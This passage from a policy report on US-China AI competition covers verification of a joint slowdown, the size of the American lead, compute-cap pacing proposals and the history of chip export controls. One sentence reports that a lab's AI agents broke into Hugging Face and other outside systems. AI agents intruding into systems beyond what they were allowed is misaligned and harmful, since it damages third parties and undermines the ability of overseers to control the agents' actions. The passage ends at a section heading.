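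American officials then took different positions on working with China. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers the speech, also reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

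Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Joe Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase means little until someone defines the guardrails.

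The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes plans for a relationship of "strategic stability". Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved.

The Cold War offers a rough comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. The hotline may have helped them trust each other, but it didn't limit weapons. If Amodei is right about the pace of AI, the United States and China don't have nine years to get from building trust to agreeing on limits.

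### What a deal would have to verify

How hard a deal between the United States and China is to check depends on what they promise. A promise to share testing methods could probably work without inspections, since neither country gains much by breaking it, but most other promises need more checking.

| Promise | What the other country would need to check | How easily a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
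| Warn of serious AI incidents | Events inside companies and armed forces | Easily, unless the incident spreads |
| Test models before release | Test results and the released model | With difficulty for public models, easily for secret ones |
| Keep humans in military decisions | How commanders actually use AI | Very easily |
| Limit the compute used in training | The number of chips and what they are doing | With difficulty for huge data centers, more easily for small ones |
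| Limit AI's role in AI research | What agents do inside each lab | Easily, without inspectors |

An agreement with China to slow AI development would most naturally start with a limit on compute. The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips and use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find them. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building or trustworthy records from the chips to check.

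Better training methods make a limit on training compute harder to enforce. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of five each year, a cheat could match that run with 6,000 chips a year later and 1,200 the year after that. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, so a deal reached soon would be easier to check than the same deal reached in 2029.

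A limit on recursive self-improvement fits Amodei's fears better but is much harder to verify, because the forbidden activity is ordinary research work done by software. Embedded evaluators could watch for it. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. This seems workable within one country, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving a Chinese inspector an employee's access, or DeepSeek giving it to an American, because the inspector could steal the methods whose development the agreement was meant to slow.

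There are ways around this, though none is easy. Each country could let its own evaluators into its labs and share limited reports with the other, but this would work only if the evaluators were independent of their government. Inspectors from neutral countries could do the same job, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. The first Soviet-American missile treaty relied on satellites, and the two countries didn't accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty. That history suggests a limit on large data centers could come well before a limit on research.

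Accelerationists are right that China would find it easier than the United States to cheat in secret. American labs have employees who talk to journalists, and American companies published details of several of their own AI incidents in 2026. Chinese labs work under a government that controls the press and can punish leaks severely. But that government also has more power to make its companies obey a deal once it decides to keep one.

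### How good the inspections must be

China could cheat on a slowdown by using a secret program to catch up with or overtake the United States, and the United States could use one to make its lead permanent. Both countries would also worry that a company might cheat without its own government catching it.

Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the earlier two-country game, each country got 3 points if both slowed down, 2 if both raced, and 4 if it raced alone. Suppose one country cheats on a deal to slow down and is caught with probability d. If it is caught, the other country races too. The cheater then expects 4 × (1 − d) + 2 × d points, or 4 − 2d, which is less than the 3 points for keeping the deal if d is above 50 percent.

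If racing risks a catastrophe, inspectors can deter cheating while catching less of it. Suppose any racing, secret or open, has a probability p of causing a catastrophe worth 0 to both countries. Cheating is then worth (1 − p) × (4 − 2d). When p is 10 percent, inspectors need to catch cheating only a third of the time. When p is 20 percent, they need to catch it one time in eight, and at 25 percent nobody gains by cheating even without inspections.

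These figures are too optimistic in one respect, because the model assumes that inspectors catch a cheat before it has gained anything. If they took a year, the cheat would keep a year's progress. Inspectors would need to catch cheating before it produced a large lead, and recursive self-improvement would give them less time to do so. The calculation also uses each government's own estimate of p. Trump's public remarks suggest that he puts it near zero. If so, before he signs anything, he should want inspections that would catch most cheating.

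### Using trade to get a deal

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that the United States threaten trade restrictions to get China to agree to a deal in which both countries slow AI development. Such a deal avoids the usual objection to a slowdown, because the United States would hold back only if China did too.

A conditional offer gives China a fairly strong reason to slow down even without the threat. In the game, China gets 3 points if it accepts and 2 if it refuses and both countries race. It can't get the 4 points for racing alone, because the United States slows down only if China does. So if China sees the race that way and trusts the inspections, it should accept.

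The threat of lost trade matters if China values a joint slowdown less than a race. A country in second place may dislike a deal that freezes it there. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth only 1.5 points to China, while a race is still worth 2. China would then refuse the deal unless refusing also lost it more than half a point in trade. The same penalty could support the inspections. If a cheat who is caught loses 2 further points in trade, inspectors need to catch only a quarter of cheats, instead of half, to deter cheating, even with no risk of catastrophe.

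Recent history suggests that carrying out the threat would hurt the United States too. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The Associated Press reported that American officials were still trying to get shipments back to appropriate levels in September 2026, when the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months. China can retaliate against American industry, and it knows that American voters dislike higher prices. A threat that would hurt the United States nearly as much as China is hard to believe, especially if the American president doesn't think the danger is serious.

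Trade threats could also damage the existing AI talks, because those began inside the trade negotiations. Chinese officials might see the demand as one more attempt to keep their country behind, and they could cite American export controls as evidence. The United States could respond to that suspicion by accepting the same limits and inspections at home. Salib's plan already requires this, but it is the part the Trump administration has shown the least interest in offering.

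## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would do to it

If China won't agree to slow down, the United States could slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts. Accelerationists think the lead is too small to risk. Most estimates put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The American lead in compute is far larger, at about nine to one, but China may already be ahead in using AI in factories.

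### Months between comparable models

The usual measure of the lead is how long ago an American model first did as well as the best current Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. American models have set every record since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

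A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, gives a recent example in which China was six months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and it scored 162. The first American model to beat that score was GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23. A gap measured this way grows every day until the next strong Chinese release and then suddenly drops, which is one reason estimates made a few weeks apart can disagree.

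The record has since risen. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which is 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies gained those 12 points in less than seven months. Chinese companies would need about ten months at the more usual rate of about 14 points a year.

Other estimates fall in the same range. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

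*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That may still be a meaningful lead, because 3 percent of the current record on Epoch AI's index is about 5 points, or four to five months of progress at the usual rate. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy, because every good model gets close to full marks.

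A lead of a few months can matter a great deal. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives doubling times of seven months for AI's abilities in software development and five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, a seven-month lead makes American models twice as capable in software development and more than two and a half times as capable in cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

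### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and published its weights later that month. The model topped one coding leaderboard, and Moonshot described it as comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable.

Kimi K3 was well behind American models when the American and British governments tested its hacking ability, even though it could match them on a popular kind of task. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026),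 takes the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in this field.

McGuire also reports that the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and of improperly obtaining training data from leading American labs. He notes that K3 often calls itself Claude when users ask, and that its writing resembles Claude's. K3's use of the name is weak evidence, because Claude has written a lot of text on the web and a model could pick up the name from there.

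David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, and by that standard K3 was a mixed result. Anyone can download it, so it can take customers away from American models. But it is too large for an ordinary computer, and McGuire says American companies make almost all the chips in the cloud data centers that can run it. He concludes that China is keeping up by relying more on American technology.

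### Why the gap in compute is larger

Estimates of the compute gap vary, but all are large. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of more than six to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* puts it at roughly ten to one.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute should put American models one to two years ahead. The measured gap is only about half that. One explanation is that companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, as RAND points out. Most of the extra American compute goes to serving customers, trying more ideas and supporting more companies. A Chinese lab can stay close by concentrating its compute on one good model.

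Chinese labs also don't have to discover everything themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed many of the field's most notable innovations, including models that reason before they answer. Labs with less compute can reproduce such an idea without repeating all the failed experiments that led to it.

Compute matters more once a model is finished. ChinaTalk compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very different numbers of virtual employees.

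### Who uses AI most widely

Adoption is the hardest part of the lead to measure, and it is where China's position looks strongest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says China's policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AGI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China's advantage is its experience applying new technology in industry. Neither paper gives a figure comparable to seven months or nine to one.

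Alexander calls the resulting strategy "fast follow". China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it spends about a decade catching up in chip production. Meanwhile it puts its slightly worse AI into robots, drones and factories. If this works, China could get more economic and military use out of AI than the United States does.

Chinese models are also spreading abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier. It also found that no American company offers a competitive open-weight model at the same price. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

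Pacing would do little to change any of this. If it freed up chips to serve customers, American AI might even become cheaper and spread faster.

### Copying the leader

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. American labs routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling them.

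The researcher Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented large distillation campaigns, in which networks of accounts hid who was querying their models. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. Chan also credits Chinese labs with serious work on efficiency, which a chip shortage forced them to do.

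Distillation lets a company skip an expensive part of training, but the company still needs chips to build a model good enough to learn from another model's answers, and more chips to serve customers. McGuire therefore thinks cutting off Chinese companies' access to American compute is the best way to limit what they gain from distillation.

Theft of model weights is a more serious threat. A thief who copies the weights has the complete model without training it. If an American company spent a year building a model and spies stole it a week later, the company's lead would be one week. Spies could also steal a lab's methods, which would help China train its next model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state.

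Faster American research doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead if Chinese labs can copy the results. If Chinese labs need about seven months to reproduce whatever American labs release, they will be about seven months behind at almost any pace of American progress. American labs could then gain more from better security than from faster research.

A slowdown may also shrink the American lead less than it seems. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. This is right in the long run, but the effect would be delayed. Chinese labs that are seven months behind still have plenty to copy, so they could probably continue at full speed until they had nearly caught up.

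### How long the lead would last

If American labs stopped completely and China kept its current speed, the United States would lose a month of its lead every month. If American labs worked at half speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. A lead of that size is enough for the one-month pause that Abu Baker concludes the leading American labs could take without waiting for China. But Amodei wants an extra year or two to work on today's models, which is more than the lead alone can provide.

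People who fear losing control of AI also have reason to protect the lead. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a backup plan in case countries fail to agree on a global pause. The most careful companies would stop together just before they could build superintelligence, "burn the lead" on safety research, and release their AI shortly before less careful competitors caught up. A six-month lead would allow six months of research on very advanced models, so losing part of the lead earlier for little benefit could leave less time for that research.

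Leopold Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* chapter of Situational Awareness, that every month of lead would matter for safety because a close race would force both sides to abandon caution. This is a good reason to want a lead, but a lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down.

### Forethought's argument from compute

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, thinks the United States has room for a slowdown of much more than seven months, for example through a cap on the compute that labs use for research. He argues that the American lead of a few months in research matters less than the lead in compute, which he puts at several years.

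His calculation starts from a national compute ratio of 9 to 1. A single American lab has a smaller advantage, with about 3.5 times the compute of a leading Chinese lab. Extra compute speeds up research because a lab can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But some experiments must wait for the results of others, so 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a lab would need about four times the compute to double its speed.

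Suppose the American lab has used up its lead, and the Chinese lab puts all its compute into research. The American lab has 3.5 times as much compute, so it can match the Chinese lab's speed with 29 percent of its own and use the other 71 percent for safety, security and customers. If it instead uses twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, that takes 57 percent of its compute, and it works about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead then grows by about five months a year.

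Parrack also calculates how much compute each country would have left after research. If China has 1 unit and uses half for research, it has 0.5 left to run AI. The United States has 9 units, so after using 0.5 for research it has 8.5 left, or 17 times as much as China. That counts the research compute only once, but if three American labs each used 0.5, the country would still have 7.5 units left, or 15 times as much. Parrack suggests that the United States could field several AI defenders for every AI attacker China had.

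He adds that pacing might not slow American labs much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and other outside systems, and it eventually notified more than 100 organizations of suspicious activity. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But this is one company's experience, and the delays were too short to show that a year-long slowdown would save as much time as it took.

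Parrack is persuasive about deployment, where more chips clearly allow more AI workers. His claim about research speed is harder to reconcile with the past. If American labs worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown by almost 11 months a year, but Epoch AI's figures show no such growth since 2023. Chinese labs could have kept pace by copying American ones. Or compute may have mattered less when people did nearly all the research, in which case Parrack's estimate may fit the coming years better than the past three.

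The argument therefore holds only if American labs keep their secrets and the compute ratio lasts. Anthropic makes similar assumptions in two scenarios for 2028, in which the United States keeps its lead only if it limits China's access to compute and disrupts distillation. To judge how low they could safely set a cap, American officials would also need to know roughly how much compute Chinese labs were using for research.

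### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety laws require much less than pacing. In November 2025, Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten how far California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal would set the United States back in the race with China. He started with the budgets of two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research at about $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, and assumed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. On those figures, testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

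People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the true figure closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the rules he expected safety advocates to ask for next. If the United States could train a model 10 times as big as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as big afterwards. He equates a tenfold increase in compute with one or two years, so the loss is only three to six days.

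The training cost Alexander assumed now looks too high. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 took less compute than 30,000 H100 chips provide in three months. At about $2 an hour per chip, that much compute would cost roughly $130 million, and $25 million of testing would add almost a fifth. But a lab's final training run is only a small part of its research spending, and the tests would still be a tiny share of the whole budget. Alexander's conclusion still holds, although the percentage depends heavily on what he compares the cost of testing with.

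A mandatory delay could reduce the American lead more than compliance expenses would. If a law made a company hold back every finished model for two weeks, and the company couldn't use the model for research in the meantime, that would use up more of the lead than Alexander's 2 percent. The testing and disclosure laws he considered needn't cause such a delay.

Alexander also considers a case in which he has underestimated the added cost by a factor of ten and lawmakers pass ten such rules, each adding 10 percent. Training would then cost twice as much, and the American advantage would fall from 10 times to 5. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by roughly four to seven months, which could be all of it. Safety rules could therefore erase the lead, as accelerationists fear, but together they would have to be far more burdensome than the laws he was discussing.

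He isn't even sure that modest rules would slow the United States relative to China. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. If this leads one company to stop one major theft, the law could preserve far more of the lead than it takes away.

### The best replies from accelerationists

Accelerationists can reply that nobody knows how much compute China has. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries, as Moonshot allegedly did in Thailand, and a count of data centers inside China would miss those chips.

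The table shows how Parrack's result changes if a Chinese lab has more compute than he thinks, again assuming that the lab spends all of it on research.

| Chinese lab's true compute | American lab's advantage | American research speed at full effort | Share of American lab's compute needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Parrack estimates | 3.5 times | 1.9 times China's | 29% |
| One and a half times as much | 2.3 times | 1.5 times China's | 43% |
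| Twice as much | 1.75 times | 1.3 times China's | 57% |
| Three and a half times as much | none | the same as China's | 100% |

Pacing remains feasible even if Parrack has missed half of a Chinese lab's compute, though with much less room for error. China could get a similar boost by pooling its chips, which Parrack also considers. If the largest American lab has a fifth of American compute, it would have only 1.8 times as much as a single national project using all of China's compute. The American government could respond by pooling compute too, but it would have to persuade or force competing companies to share.

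The more worrying reply is that small delays compound if AI speeds up its own development. At the usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a one-month lead is a little over one point. If progress became three times as fast, the same month would be three and a half points. Noahpinion cautions that it is still unclear how much automated research will speed up progress, but a country planning for the worst has reason to take a large speedup seriously.

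In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. Accelerationists could use this estimate to argue that China would get there first, since a year is longer than the American lead.

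But that estimate compares American labs under a cap with the same labs without one, and Chinese labs have less compute. By Parrack's figures, 15 percent of an American lab's compute is about half of a Chinese lab's total. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap spends 64 percent of its compute on making AI more capable. If a Chinese lab did the same, the capped American lab would have about four-fifths as much compute for this research as the Chinese lab and would work about nine-tenths as fast. The United States would lose only about one month of its lead each year.

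Copying would make the loss much bigger. The same cap would cut American research to about half its current speed. If Chinese labs could keep up their recent pace by copying, they would erase a seven-month lead in a little over a year. They would then have nothing better to copy and would have to rely on their own smaller supply of compute. Losing the lead in models just as AI was becoming more powerful would be a serious setback for the United States, but the country would still have far more chips for running AI and could lift the cap if China began to pull ahead.

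Accelerationists doubt that the government would end a temporary slowdown, because temporary rules tend to stay. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of them permanent and kept renewing others until 2020. Alexander concedes that activists usually start with small requests and then make larger ones. But biologists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 agreed the next year to resume most of them under safety rules.

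A cap that poses little threat to the American lead today could end that lead if it is still in force in the 2030s, when Alexander thinks China may solve its chip shortage. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the cap an expiry date, or by tying it to China's research spending so that it rises automatically when China speeds up. An expiry date is easy to write, though Congress can always extend it. A cap tied to Chinese spending would be more flexible, but it would depend on estimates of Chinese compute that accelerationists distrust.

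## The rules on selling AI chips to China since 2022

The American lead would survive a slowdown for longer if China had less compute, and China's compute depends partly on which chips American companies may sell there. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has tightened the rules, relaxed them for some chips and tightened them again. As of December 2026, an American company can apply to sell China some older chips, but it has almost no chance of getting permission to sell the best ones.

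### How the controls work

An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a license and reviews the applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason to grant it, so few companies apply. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the details of each sale without that presumption. A change in review policy can therefore open a market even though every sale still needs a license.

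Whether a chip needs a license depends mainly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is how many trillion operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. It does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

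Since January 2026, BIS has also used memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, to decide how to review an application. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so a chip with a low score can still run models well for customers if its memory is fast.

Applications to sell a chip to buyers in China now get case-by-case review if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

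| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth | Review policy for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

### From the first limits to a worldwide framework

The Biden administration's first rule, of October 7, 2022, applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon made the A800, a version with slower links, and sold it legally in China. It later did the same with its next chip, the H100.

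The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. The stated purpose was to keep China from getting technology to modernize its military. The rule dropped the test of link speed and added limits on how much performance a company could pack into a small chip. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just under the new limits. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's performance score, but its memory is faster. A weakness of published limits is that chip designers can work out from them exactly what they may still sell.

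In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued worldwide chip export rules, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also put controls on the weights of some advanced models.

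Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. But it didn't formally repeal the framework for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period in which companies couldn't be sure which older requirements still applied.

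It had been unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could buy chips without a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it could not, and that the requirement dated from November 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

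### The H20 and H200 deals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use it. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied against the restriction, the administration said it would grant licenses for the same chip, which had not been modified. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

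Trump then allowed sales of a much better chip, the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's score. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, and in December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States got 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff applies when the chips enter the country.

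The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. It moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a seller must show that:

- exports to China won't delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity needed for American customers
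- total shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States
- the sale doesn't break the separate rules against military use
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance

The first two conditions protect American supply, and BIS can check them fairly easily against sales records. The limits on military use and remote users are much harder to enforce, because the chips will be inside Chinese data centers where American inspectors can't freely go.

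The rule relaxed only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial, as did sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

### How many chips China received

License applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish the records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

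EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers. The table groups subsidiaries with their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
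| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These buyers account for 572,000 chips, leaving about 308,000 for others. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though according to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

The records date from May 11, 2026, and describe the chips as approved but not shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

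Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved. It would still be roughly three times as many as a lab would need to train a model with 10^26 operations in three months.

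On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

China's government also held back sales. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. They then blocked imports of the H200 until August 2026, when they began to approve deliveries case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In practice this meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the January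 policy allowed chips to go there, while exports to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

China's motive was probably to protect demand for chips from its own makers, such as Huawei. A sale needs both governments' consent, so American license approvals alone are a poor guide to how much compute China gains.

### Smuggling and remote access

Chinese companies can also get American chips without a license. In a typical smuggling scheme, a company outside China buys chips, pretending they are for its own use, and someone then moves them to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that the restricted chips in China are equivalent to roughly a million H100s, about ten times the number Nvidia appears to have delivered under license in its best quarter. If the estimate is anywhere near right, enforcement has mattered more than licensing.

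With remote access, the chips never enter China. A Chinese lab rents time on a data center in a country such as Thailand and sends it work over the internet. This was largely legal until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces the exemption to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a language model.

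Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of smuggling chips. Its ordinary business is selling Chinese companies remote access to computing power in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, it reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the government's account of the inquiry, which the Commerce Department opened in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible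 false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia.

None of this proves that Megaspeed broke the law, and the American statement refers only to crimes that "may have occurred". Even if investigators clear the company of smuggling, it was still letting Chinese companies use chips they couldn't have bought.

The case also divided the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, trade diplomacy affected enforcement as well as the rules.

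### The November 2026 rule

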